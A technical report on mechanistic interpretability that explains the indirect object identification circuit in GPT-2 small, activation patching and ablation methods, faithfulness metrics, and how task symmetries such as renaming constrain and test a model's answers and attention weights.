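# Symmetry and invariance tests for transformer circuits

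## Circuits, activation patching and the indirect object task

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, rates "Mary" as a much more likely next word than "John". The model learned to do this from its training text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such behavior by finding the parts of a trained network that matter for a task and working out what each part computes.

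Researchers rely heavily on controlled changes to the prompt. If they exchange the two names everywhere, the right answer becomes "John". If they exchange only the first two names, so that the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the right answer is still "Mary". Any account of how a model does the task has to fit this pattern, so these changes can be used to test it. How much we learn from a passed test is harder to judge, and depends partly on how researchers find mechanisms.

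The example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which calls the task indirect object identification. The subject of the second clause is a name that occurs twice, and the right completion is the indirect object, a name that occurs once. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. They chose only words that the model treats as a single unit, so that prompts from the same template line up position by position. Each template comes in an ABBA order, as in the opening example (Mary, John, John, then Mary as the answer), and a BABA order, with the first two names exchanged.

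### What a transformer is made of

A transformer such as GPT-2 first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

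GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query, and it compares this query with a key from every position up to that point; the better the match, the more weight that position gets. The head then collects a third vector, the value, from the positions it attends to, in proportion to those weights. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

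$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices that form the value and write it back into the stream. Two separate things are going on in this formula. Queries and keys fix the weights $A_{ij}$, and so where the information comes from. The product $W_O W_V$ fixes what the head copies once it attends there. Some heads copy rather literally: attend to "Mary", and the logit of "Mary" goes up.

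An early head can therefore influence a later one by changing its queries or keys, which redirects its attention, or by changing its values, which alters what it moves. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. MLPs have been harder to interpret, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis.

### The logit difference

Wang and colleagues mainly measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Since softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". These odds compare only the two names, and many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The correct name had an average probability of only 49%. A stricter measure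 counts a prompt as solved only if the correct name is the model's top prediction overall. On this measure, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%, while Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report 92% on their own prompts in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

The logit difference compares the two names and ignores every other word. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which raises both names equally, perhaps because it detects that a name should come next, cancels out, leaving only the effects specific to choosing between them. Contributions to the residual stream also add up almost linearly in the logit difference, which makes it possible to measure how much each head contributes. However, if the model starts out favouring the wrong name, an intervention that simply damages the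 model will lower that name's logit and improve the logit difference without helping the model identify the right name.

### Circuits and ablation

One can draw a model's computation as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the information they pass to one another as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out some task. The obvious way to check the claim is to disable, or ablate, everything outside the circuit and see whether the circuit still does the task. There are several ways to ablate a component.

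Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. This is simple but a little arbitrary, since later layers may depend on the component's average output as if it were a constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts used three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", so that no name repeats and no single completion is right. Averaging over these prompts removes information about which names appear and about one of them being repeated, while keeping grammatical information common to all the prompts. An average over ordinary task prompts would have preserved the information about repetition. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a single other prompt.

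The choice of ablation can determine which connections belong to the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One connection matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information and the connection seems unnecessary. Zeroing removes the information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Neither result is wrong. The experimenter has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task, or the choice of ablation will settle it by default.

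*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these interventions on one scale. Suppose a component has activation 3 on a prompt and 1 on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. Call the first value +1 and the second −1. The midpoint, 2, is then 0 on the scale and gives no information about which of the two prompts was used. Setting the activation to zero puts it at −2 on the scale, well past the −1 of a complete swap, even though the experimenter only meant to remove information. The position of mean ablation on the scale depends on the mean.

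### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another prompt. It is the same operation as resample ablation, and some authors call it an interchange intervention. Take the opening prompt and a variant that ends "Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". The experiment needs three forward passes:

1. Run the model on the variant and store its activations.
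2. Run it on the opening prompt, unaltered, and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the opening prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen head with the stored output, let all later layers recompute, and record the logit difference once more.

If the logit difference falls, the head's output carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. If it falls below zero, the model now gives "John" the higher logit.

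The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Noising puts activations from the variant into the original run, which tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer. Denoising puts activations from the original run into a run on the variant, which tests whether the original activation is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components that feed a third. If either component is sufficient on its own, noising one of them changes nothing because the other is still intact, and an experimenter who only tried noising would conclude that neither matters. If the third component needs both, denoising one at a time changes nothing. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role.

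Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, a narrower version of activation patching in which the replaced activation reaches only chosen destinations, such as the queries of certain later heads. Path patching can show which later heads a given head matters to, whereas ordinary patching shows only that the head matters.

### Faithfulness

Once a circuit is on the table, its faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when one ablates everything outside it. In terms of the logit difference,

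$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{average logit difference of the circuit alone}}{\text{average logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%$$

The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed fell 0.46 short of the denominator of 3.56, so its score was 3.10/3.56, or 87%. Mueller and colleagues use a variant that first subtracts the logit difference of a model with every component ablated from both the numerator and the denominator. A score of zero then means that the circuit does no better than an empty one.

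The 87% score depends on how the test is run and which prompts are used. The score fell when Miller and colleagues repeated the test with resampled rather than mean activations. It rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, and in the version closest to the original hypothesis the median was well over 100%. It also rose when they computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of dividing one average by the other. Scores varied a lot from prompt to prompt and were consistently higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts, although the order of the first two names does not affect the right answer.

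### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Most work on this task starts from the circuit that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022. They built it backwards, though it is easier to describe from input to output. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that this token has occurred before, and where. *Induction heads* produce much the same result less directly. An earlier head copies information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went", and the induction heads, acting at the second "John", use that information to attend to "went". Earlier work had found that induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier, they make B more likely when A recurs. Here their output seems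 to point to the earlier name instead.

The *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the final token, "to". They attend to the second "John", read what the earlier heads wrote there about the repeated name and its position, and pass it to the queries of the *name-mover heads*. This turns the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers, also acting at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to into the output.

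Several experiments support these roles. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues replaced the input from the S-inhibition heads with activations from three-name prompts, attention shifted towards the first "John". To test copying, they computed what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tried to exploit the circuit's reliance on repetition. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the error rate stayed at 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the errors. They concede that someone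 could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

The circuit also contains two *negative name-mover heads*, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to and so work against the correct answer here. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. They called eight of these *backup name movers* and guessed that the model had learned the redundancy through dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such heads switch on when needed. Of the ten heads in this circuit that their intervention could reach, seven responded in proportion to the strength of the upstream signal, and all seven were already opposing that signal in the intact model. On this account, ablation weakens their opposition by removing the signal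 they oppose, which looks like repair.

With the backups, the circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues did not ablate the MLPs when they tested it. The model can lose any single MLP after the first and still do the task, but it fails if it loses all of them. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the complete circuit missed it by 0.46, so faithfulness alone does not single out the complete circuit. To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from each circuit and from the whole model, then compared the results. The complete circuit tracked the model better when they removed heads at random or a class at a time, but a deliberate search for bad cases found removals where it differed from the model by up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. It is also unclear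 whether the task has a single circuit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed three heads to carry the answer in GPT-2 small but two in similarly accurate models of the same architecture.

### Why patching needs a second prompt

Unlike zero ablation, patching needs a second prompt to supply the replacement activation, and the experiment can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds components that deal with who the person is but misses any that register that the answer should be a country. Choosing the second prompt therefore means choosing a transformation of the first, which determines what question the experiment can answer. Suppose the original prompt in the indirect object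 task is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a head passes on only which name is repeated. Patching the head from a prompt that instead ends "Mary gave a drink to" should change the model's answer. Patching it from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should change nothing, since the repeated name is still "John" and the head's activation is the same. A head that passes on only whether the repeated name came first or second would respond to both patches. If the second prompt has no repeated name, the patch picks up the detection of repetition itself. The second prompt can even change the task. Mueller and colleagues note that if it replaces one name with a random one, the model has to choose the indirect object over a random name.

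## Symmetries of a task and of a model's answers

Patching between two prompts is only informative if the experimenter knows how the correct answer changes between them. In the indirect object task, the experimenter can work this out without running the model, and the result would hold even if GPT-2 small got every prompt wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model's answers change in the same way.

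### Transformations, invariance and equivariance

A transformation is a rule $g$ that turns each prompt $p$ in some set into another prompt $g(p)$ in the same set. Let $y(p)$ be the correct answer to $p$. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, distinguish two ways in which the correct answer can respond. It is invariant if it stays the same,

$$y(g(p)) = y(p),$$

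and equivariant if it changes in step with the prompt,

$$y(g(p)) = g(y(p)).$$

The second equation only makes sense if $g$ also acts on answers. Exchanging two names does, since it turns the answer "Mary" into "John". Lutz and colleagues study transformers that classify a new example after receiving a few labeled ones in the prompt. Shuffling the labeled examples doesn't change the correct label for the new one, which is an invariance. If labels 0 and 1 are swapped in all the labeled examples, the correct label for the new one is swapped too, which is an equivariance. A transformation is a task symmetry if one of the two equations holds for every prompt in the set.

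If two transformations preserve the task, so does applying one after the other. A group is a collection of transformations that contains all such combinations, the transformation that does nothing, and an inverse for each member. Some useful changes to a prompt have no inverse. For example, if every place is replaced with "school", the original place can't be recovered from the result. Swapping "store" and "school" wherever they occur does have an inverse, because a second swap restores the original prompt.

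The orbit of a prompt is the set of all prompts that the group can turn it into, $\{g(p) : g \in G\}$. Orbits get large quickly. Suppose we use one template from Wang and colleagues with a fixed place and object, and $G$ contains every rearrangement of their 100 first names. A prompt with two different names then has an orbit of 100 × 99 = 9,900 prompts, one for each ordered pair of different names. Adding the order swap doubles this to 19,800.

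### Four versions of one prompt

The table shows the opening example and three transformations of it. The token signal encodes which name occurs twice, and the position signal encodes which of the first two slots holds that name.

| Transformation | Prompt | Answer | Repeated name (token signal) | Slot of the repeated name (position signal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John | second |
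| Renaming | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Mary | second |
| Order swap | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John | first |
| Subject swap | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Mary | first |

Renaming is the same as an order swap followed by a subject swap. The order swap turns the original into "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The subject swap then changes the last "John" to "Mary", which gives the renamed prompt. Doing the subject swap first gives the same result.

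The arithmetic is simple if each signal is a sign. Let $t$ be +1 when the repeated name is John and −1 when it is Mary, and let $q$ be +1 when that name is in the second slot and −1 when it is in the first. Then

$$\text{order swap: } (t, q) \mapsto (t, -q)$$
$$\text{subject swap: } (t, q) \mapsto (-t, -q)$$
$$\text{renaming: } (t, q) \mapsto (-t, q)$$

Applying any of these three transformations twice restores the original, and applying two different ones in succession has the same effect as applying the third. Together with the identity, which changes nothing, they form a group of four elements.

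Because the subject swap reverses both signals, Wang and colleagues also patched from prompts with only the order swapped, which isolates the position signal. The model's answers do not help to separate the signals, because a model could answer all four prompts correctly either by finding the repeated name and choosing the other one, or by finding the repeated name's slot and choosing whatever is in the other slot.

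Replacing the place is a simpler invariance. If Mary and John go to the school instead of the store, the answer is still "Mary", and neither signal changes. The order swap doesn't change the answer either, but it moves the repeated name to a different slot. So an answer can stay the same even when some of the information the model uses to work it out has changed.

### Which relabelings are admissible

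Renaming preserves the indirect object task because nothing in the task depends on who Mary and John are. But exchanging "Paris" and "Rome" does not preserve the task of completing "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The exchange leaves "France" unchanged, so an equivariant answer would still be "France", but the correct completion of "Rome is the capital of" is "Italy". The task depends on which capital belongs to which country, and the model must know this before it reads the prompt. Exchanging "France" and "Italy" as well would restore the correct pairing.

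Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, turn this into a definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the vocabulary and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the relation on which the task relies, such as the set of all pairs of a capital and its country. A relabeling $\pi$ rearranges the vocabulary one-to-one. The admissible relabelings are those that preserve the relation:

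$$\mathrm{Aut}(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{R}) = \{\pi : w \in \mathcal{R} \Leftrightarrow \pi(w) \in \mathcal{R}\}$$

Mathematicians call this the automorphism group of the relation. Exchanging only the two cities violates the condition, because it turns (Paris, France) into (Rome, France), which is not in $\mathcal{R}$. Exchanging the countries as well satisfies the condition.

The more relations a task depends on, the fewer relabelings are admissible. If the prompts also asked which countries border Spain, even exchanging both France with Italy and Paris with Rome would no longer be admissible. Musat and colleagues contrast tasks that need memorized associations with tasks that a model can solve from the prompt alone. In a simple example of the second kind, any two tokens appear in sequence early in the prompt, and when the first appears again, the model has to predict the second. A model that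 solves this task by relating tokens to one another, rather than by memorizing particular tokens, can also handle tokens that were not in its training data.

They count the indirect object task in this broad class. The task still requires a little knowledge, because the model has to tell names from other words. The names can be rearranged in any way, but swapping "Mary" with "store" produces nonsense.

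That is a claim about first names in these templates, and it can fail elsewhere. The templates that Wang and colleagues used contain no pronoun for either person, so the names' gender doesn't affect the right answer. Gender does matter in a prompt with a pronoun, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, he gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". If the two names are exchanged, "he" still refers to John, so the answer is still "Mary", but it would become "John" if the renaming rule held. A link between a name and a pronoun works like a link between a city and a country. One could still exchange John with another man.

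A name's frequency, by contrast, does not restrict the task's symmetry, because a rare name is as correct an answer as a common one, though frequency may well affect how well the model performs. If the names were not all single tokens, exchanging a short name with a longer one could change the length of the prompt and move later words, so the exchange would no longer be a relabeling of the vocabulary in the sense just given.

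### A dataset standing in for a task

Invariance is harder to judge for objects than for names. Replacing a drink with a book doesn't change who receives it, but Wang and colleagues doubted that the model's answers would be equally unaffected. Replying to a reader of *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*, the post that accompanied their paper, they pointed out that a bone might well go to "a dog", while a kiss makes a person's name more likely. They expected additional components to use the object's meaning and interfere with the circuit they had described.

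Replacing "kiss" with "bone" is a task symmetry if the task is to choose between Mary and John, but not if the task is to predict the next word, because a good predictor should give "a" more probability with "bone" than with "kiss". The same sentence can be used for either task, and the experimenter decides which one it represents when choosing how to score the answer.

The choice of prompts has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues describe the task as predicting the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They also give an algorithm that suffices for it: find all the names, remove any that occur more than once, and output the remaining name. The description and the algorithm give the same answer on every prompt in their dataset. They give different answers if Mary is mentioned a second time, for example if the words "Mary was happy" are added between the two clauses. John still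 gives the drink, so the answer is still Mary, but the algorithm removes both names and has nothing left to output.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small gets this prompt right, with about 89% confidence. The post *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…* tested a similar change on 128 matched pairs of prompts. In the control version of each pair, John and Mary went to a place such as Cedar Park, and in the other they went to Mary Park, so that both names occurred twice. The right name had the higher logit in 95.4% of the control prompts and in 94.5% of those with the extra "Mary", and the average logit difference fell by only 0.23. The duplicate-token heads did respond to the repetition. From the "Mary" in the park's name, they put a little over half of their attention on the earlier "Mary", compared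 with almost none from the neutral word in the same place.

These results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' adversarial prompts, where a whole extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate to 23%. The templates differ, and so does the role of the extra name, since a woman who had a good day, unlike a park, could plausibly be the next person to give something away. Testing whether that is the reason would require prompts matched in every other respect. In either case, most readers would consider the task invariant to an added mention of Mary, but the algorithm is not invariant to it.

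The prompts that researchers leave out also help to define the task. Wang and colleagues were open about choosing an easy case. In the companion post they call this "streetlight interpretability", because they looked for behavior that was crisp and algorithmic enough to explain. A later reviewer on the same page recalls that one of the paper's peer reviewers objected to its definition of indirect object identification, and agrees with the objection. When someone claims that a transformation preserves a task, it is reasonable to ask whether they mean the task in ordinary English or a set of filled-in templates.

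### Measuring a model's symmetry

The model respects a symmetry if its answer $f(p)$ satisfies the same equation as $y$. For invariances, *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) calls a model coherent if it gives the same distribution over answers to a question and to every transformed version that preserves the task. This standard is strict because it covers the probabilities as well as the top answer.

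A coherent model can still be wrong. For example, a model that always completes the indirect object prompt with the repeated name outputs "John" for the original prompt and "Mary" for the renamed one. Its answers change with the names, as coherence requires, but both are wrong. Mohri and colleagues prove that replacing a model with the nearest coherent one never moves it further from an ideal model, if the ideal model is itself coherent and distance is measured suitably. This replacement would not change the model that always picks the repeated name, because that model is already coherent.

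Conversely, a model that answers every prompt in an orbit correctly must respect the symmetry on that orbit. Suppose instead that the model, which can only choose between the two names, errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of a set of prompts, and that $g$ permutes this set. The answers to $p$ and $g(p)$ are inconsistent only if exactly one of them is wrong, so this happens for at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of the prompts.

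Consistency can also be measured directly. One applies every transformation in the group, reverses its effect on each answer, and takes the share that agrees with the most common result:

$$C(p) = \max_a \frac{|\{g \in G : g^{-1}(f(g(p))) = a\}|}{|G|}$$

On the four prompts in the table, a model that always answers "Mary" scores 1/2. Reversing the exchange of names turns its answers to the renamed and subject-swapped prompts into "John", while its other two answers remain "Mary". A model that always picks the repeated name scores 1, even though its accuracy is zero. The measure can be computed without an answer key, which helps when correct answers are hard to obtain.

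Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, use a different measure, called alpha-covariance. They also reverse the renamings, but then count how many different answers are left. If $n$ versions of a prompt leave $u$ different answers, the score is

$$1 - \frac{u - 1}{n - 1}$$

This works for the long outputs they study, where an inconsistent model can produce a new answer each time. It would be a poor choice for the indirect object task. With ten versions and two possible answers, a nine-to-one split and an even split both score 8/9, while the share $C(p)$ would be 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

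Tests like these are older than most work on circuits. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a black-box method for testing language models that includes invariance tests. The tester changes a detail that should not matter, such as the city named in a message to an airline, and counts how often the model's sentiment classification changes.

*GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a 2024 post, reports the most thorough behavioral test for the indirect object task. The test ran GPT-2 small on all of the about 9 million prompts that can be made by filling the original BABA templates with the original names, places and objects. The model gave the wrong name the higher logit in 1.35% of them. Renaming a prompt in this set always produces another prompt in the set, so by the bound above, a prompt and its renamed version can get inconsistent answers at most 2.7% of the time.

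The errors clustered on certain names. When Lisa gave something to Katie, the logit difference averaged 0.02, compared with 1.82 when Lisa gave it to anyone else. The averages were also low, between 0.20 and 0.28, when Lisa gave it to Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay. All of these names are ordinary and were on the original list. The post does not establish why the model does worse when Lisa is the giver. The larger GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large erred on only 0.044% and 0.064% of the same prompts, and a quick search found no comparable cluster in either.

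GPT-2 small's answers are close to equivariant under renaming, but its logits are much less so. Under an exact symmetry, the logit difference between the correct name and the other name would be the same for any pair of names, and a difference of 0.02 is far below the average of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported. They put the standard deviation of the logit difference at about 40% and had no good explanation for the variation.

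### The failures with "the keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports what looks like a much larger failure of invariance. It tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts built from 29 names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence templates. The model's overall accuracy was 79.7%, but most of its failures involved one object. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts (93.3%) that used "the keys", compared with 19 of the 255 (7.5%) that used the other seven objects. None of those seven had a failure rate above 16.2%. The failure rate with "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3% over five random seeds, so the result does not depend on one draw of prompts.

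Accuracy on each template was within 4 percentage points of the overall rate, but similar accuracy doesn't establish invariance. If the model is right 80% of the time on each of two templates, its answers could agree on every prompt, or its errors could fall on entirely different prompts, leaving only 60% agreement. Distinguishing these cases requires putting the same names, place and object into both templates and comparing the answers pair by pair.

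The result for "the keys" depends on how the audit scored the answers. The model generated three tokens, always taking the most likely one, and a trial succeeded only if the first word among them was the right name, so "the" counted as a failure just as a wrong name did. English has many phrases like "the keys to the car" and "the keys to the house", so "the" is a likely continuation of "gave the keys to" whether or not the model has identified the recipient. The audit's other objects included "the ball", "the gift" and "the bag", which didn't cause this problem, so it probably comes from something about "keys" rather than from the article before the object.

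The audit's initial explanation was that the object interfered with the task and made the model predict the wrong name. The paper does not report which words the model produced on these 45 prompts, so they could be wrong names or ordinary English continuations. Comparing the two names' logits on the same prompts would show whether the object interferes. If "John" has the higher logit, it does. If "Mary" still does, the model is choosing the recipient correctly, and replacing the object only changes how likely any name is to come next. The exhaustive test of 9 million prompts does not help here, because nearly all of the original templates have the form "a [object]", which does not fit "keys".

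The audit also describes its accuracy as within the range reported by Wang and colleagues. But they did not measure how often the right name was the top prediction, so their figures are compatible with the audit's accuracy but do not confirm it.

The paper uses a sparse autoencoder to look for a cause inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionary here has 24,576 features for the residual stream at layer 8. One feature was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones, and a public catalog of such features lists its meaning as cryptographic keys. One could speculate that the model mistakes house keys for encryption keys and loses track of the names.

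One test of this explanation was to subtract the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every position. If the feature caused the failures, this should have raised accuracy on the 45 prompts. Instead, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two, and accuracy on the other prompts did not change. The audit was also repeated with other seeds, and different features ranked highest in all four runs. A simple classifier could predict failures from the raw activations about as well as from the hundred best features.

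The paper concludes that the feature is a correlate of failure and that the simplest causal explanation is wrong. It leaves open whether several features act together or the damage happens in an earlier layer. Any feature that responds to the word "keys" would correlate strongly with failure in this dataset, since nearly all prompts with "keys" fail and most failures contain it. The ablation also used the same scoring rule as the rest of the audit. If the model's usual continuation is "the", removing one feature may not make a name the top prediction, even if it affects the choice between Mary and John.

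### Renaming variables in code and logic

Computer code has a cleaner symmetry than English. If a programmer consistently renames a variable, and the new name is not already in use, the program does the same thing as before. Logicians call this alpha-equivalence. For example, $\lambda x.\,x + 1$ and $\lambda y.\,y + 1$ are the same function. Variable names are interchangeable, but words like "if" and symbols like "+" have to stay fixed.

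Models much larger than GPT-2 small do not respect this symmetry reliably. Işık and Li cite a 2026 study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which the performance of large language models on coding tasks dropped by up to 70% under changes that preserve a program's meaning. Renaming was only one of those changes, but Işık and Li say that several other studies, some from 2025, looked at renaming more closely and also found significant drops.

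It isn't surprising that a model trained on human code relies on variable names. Programmers call a variable "total" because it holds a total. The name doesn't affect the program's behavior, but in the training data it is good evidence of that behavior. A task can therefore have an exact symmetry that is absent from the data a model learns it from. The same may be true of first names, which differ in how often they occur and in what contexts.

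Işık and Li argue that more varied training data cannot fully solve the problem, because a standard transformer gives every token its own learned vector. Their Symbol-Invariant Transformer makes exact symmetry part of the architecture. It processes one copy of the input, or stream, for each interchangeable symbol:

1. In a symbol's own stream, that symbol gets a vector meaning roughly "this one". All other interchangeable symbols get a shared placeholder, and ordinary tokens keep their usual vectors.
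2. Every stream passes through attention and MLP layers with the same weights.
3. To share information, the model averages the streams. Wherever a symbol occurs, it then puts back the version from that symbol's own stream, and each stream can attend to the combined result.
4. At the output, each symbol's score comes from its own stream, while the scores of ordinary tokens are averages over all streams.

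The indirect object prompt shows why this works when the two names are treated as interchangeable symbols. Mary's stream contains "When this-one and other went to the store, other gave a drink to". John's contains "When other and this-one went to the store, this-one gave a drink to". Swapping the names swaps the contents of the two streams. Since the streams share all their weights and an average does not depend on order, the scores of the two names swap too. Işık and Li prove the general statement that renaming the input renames the output in the same way. They call this property invariance, but this report calls it equivariance.

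They tested the model on logic problems that required finding assignments that make a formula true. They report strong results with symbols the model had not seen in training, and better performance than GPT-5.2 on problems in linear temporal logic, which describes how conditions change over time. The guarantee requires more streams as the number of symbols grows. It also depends on someone declaring in advance which symbols are interchangeable. The rules of the language determine this in logic and programming, but in English a single pronoun can make the declaration wrong.

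### Inferences from an approximate symmetry

GPT-2 small has no such guarantee, and its symmetry under renaming is only approximate. Even approximate symmetry excludes some explanations of how it does the task. Suppose the model ranked names in a fixed order and always chose the higher-ranked name in the prompt. It would choose the same name after the two names were swapped and be right in exactly one of the two cases, so it would err on half of all prompts. Its actual error rate is 1.35%, so it could answer at most 2.7% of the prompts this way.

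The same 9 million prompts cannot exclude an even cruder rule. In the BABA order, the right answer is always the second name in the sentence, so a model that copied the second name every time would get all of them right and would be perfectly equivariant under renaming. Only the order swap reveals this rule, since the right answer in an ABBA prompt is the first name. Wang and colleagues included both orders, so their 99.3% rules it out. Each transformation tests only those explanations that predict a different answer after it, and adding millions of prompts from the same orbit does not test any others.

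An approximate symmetry is also compatible with a preference for certain names that works alongside a more general mechanism. Suppose that the mechanism contributes the same margin $m$ whatever the names are, and that each name $x$ also has a fixed bias $b(x)$. If $S$ is the repeated name and $I$ is the right answer, the logit difference is

$$\Delta(I, S) = m + b(I) - b(S)$$

The model makes a mistake only when the bias against the right name is larger than $m$, so a low error rate limits the bias without showing that it is zero. We can measure the bias by exchanging the names, which reverses the sign of the bias terms. The average logit difference over a prompt and its renamed version is then $m$, and half the gap between the two values is the bias. If Lisa and Katie fit this pattern and $m$ is close to 3.56, the logit difference should rise from 0.02 to about 7 when Katie gives something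 to Lisa. A much smaller value would mean that the two names interact in a way that a fixed preference for each cannot describe.

Either result would concern a part of the model that the published algorithm leaves out. That algorithm, "Output the name that is not repeated", treats all names alike, so it predicts the same margin for Lisa and Katie as for Mary and John. Researchers can still use it to explain the average margin, and for patching they can choose prompts that the model answers correctly both before and after the transformation. But choosing prompts this way selects the cases in which the symmetry holds, so a circuit found on them may not account for Lisa and Katie.

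A symmetry in a model's answers also need not appear in the components that produce them. Lutz and colleagues describe a transformer that carries out a perfectly symmetric procedure but stores its intermediate results in a coordinate system that rotates from layer to layer. Its predictions are equivariant, but its activations look disordered. Inferring constraints on a model's weights from the symmetry of its answers requires further assumptions about the architecture or how the model was trained.

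## What a task symmetry implies about weights and attention heads

A tempting argument leads from the symmetry of a task to the inside of a model:

1. In the indirect object task, nothing depends on which first names appear.
2. The model gives the right answer under every renaming.
3. Therefore its computation does not depend on which names appear.
4. Therefore its attention heads treat all names alike.

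Steps 1 and 2 concern the task and the model's answers. If both hold, the answers are equivariant under renaming, and step 3 follows as long as "computation" means the function from prompts to answers. Step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because it is about weights and they are not. If step 4 were true, though, it would restrict the weights enough that we could write down their form, and that form is a useful guide to what to look for in a trained model.

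### Scores that ignore which name is which

Represent each name by a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that name's own place and 0 everywhere else, and leave positions aside. A head's attention scores between names, before the softmax, then form a matrix $S$, where $S_{uv}$ is the score when the query comes from name $u$ and the key from name $v$. The head treats all names alike if every renaming $\pi$ leaves the scores unchanged:

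$$S_{\pi(u)\pi(v)} = S_{uv}$$

Some renaming turns Mary into John, so the score of Mary with Mary must equal the score of John with John, and all the diagonal entries are the same. Some renaming turns the pair (Mary, John) into any other pair of different names, so all the off-diagonal entries are the same too. Call the off-diagonal value $b$ and the diagonal value $a + b$. Then

$$S = aI + b\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

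where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is the matrix of all ones. For 100 names, the symmetry reduces 10,000 numbers to two. The score can depend only on whether the two names are the same.

With three names, $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, the matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Exchanging the second and third names swaps the last two rows and the last two columns, which leaves the matrix unchanged. If the entry for Mary and John were 2 instead of 1, the exchange would move the 2 to the entry for Mary and Lisa, and the symmetry would fail.

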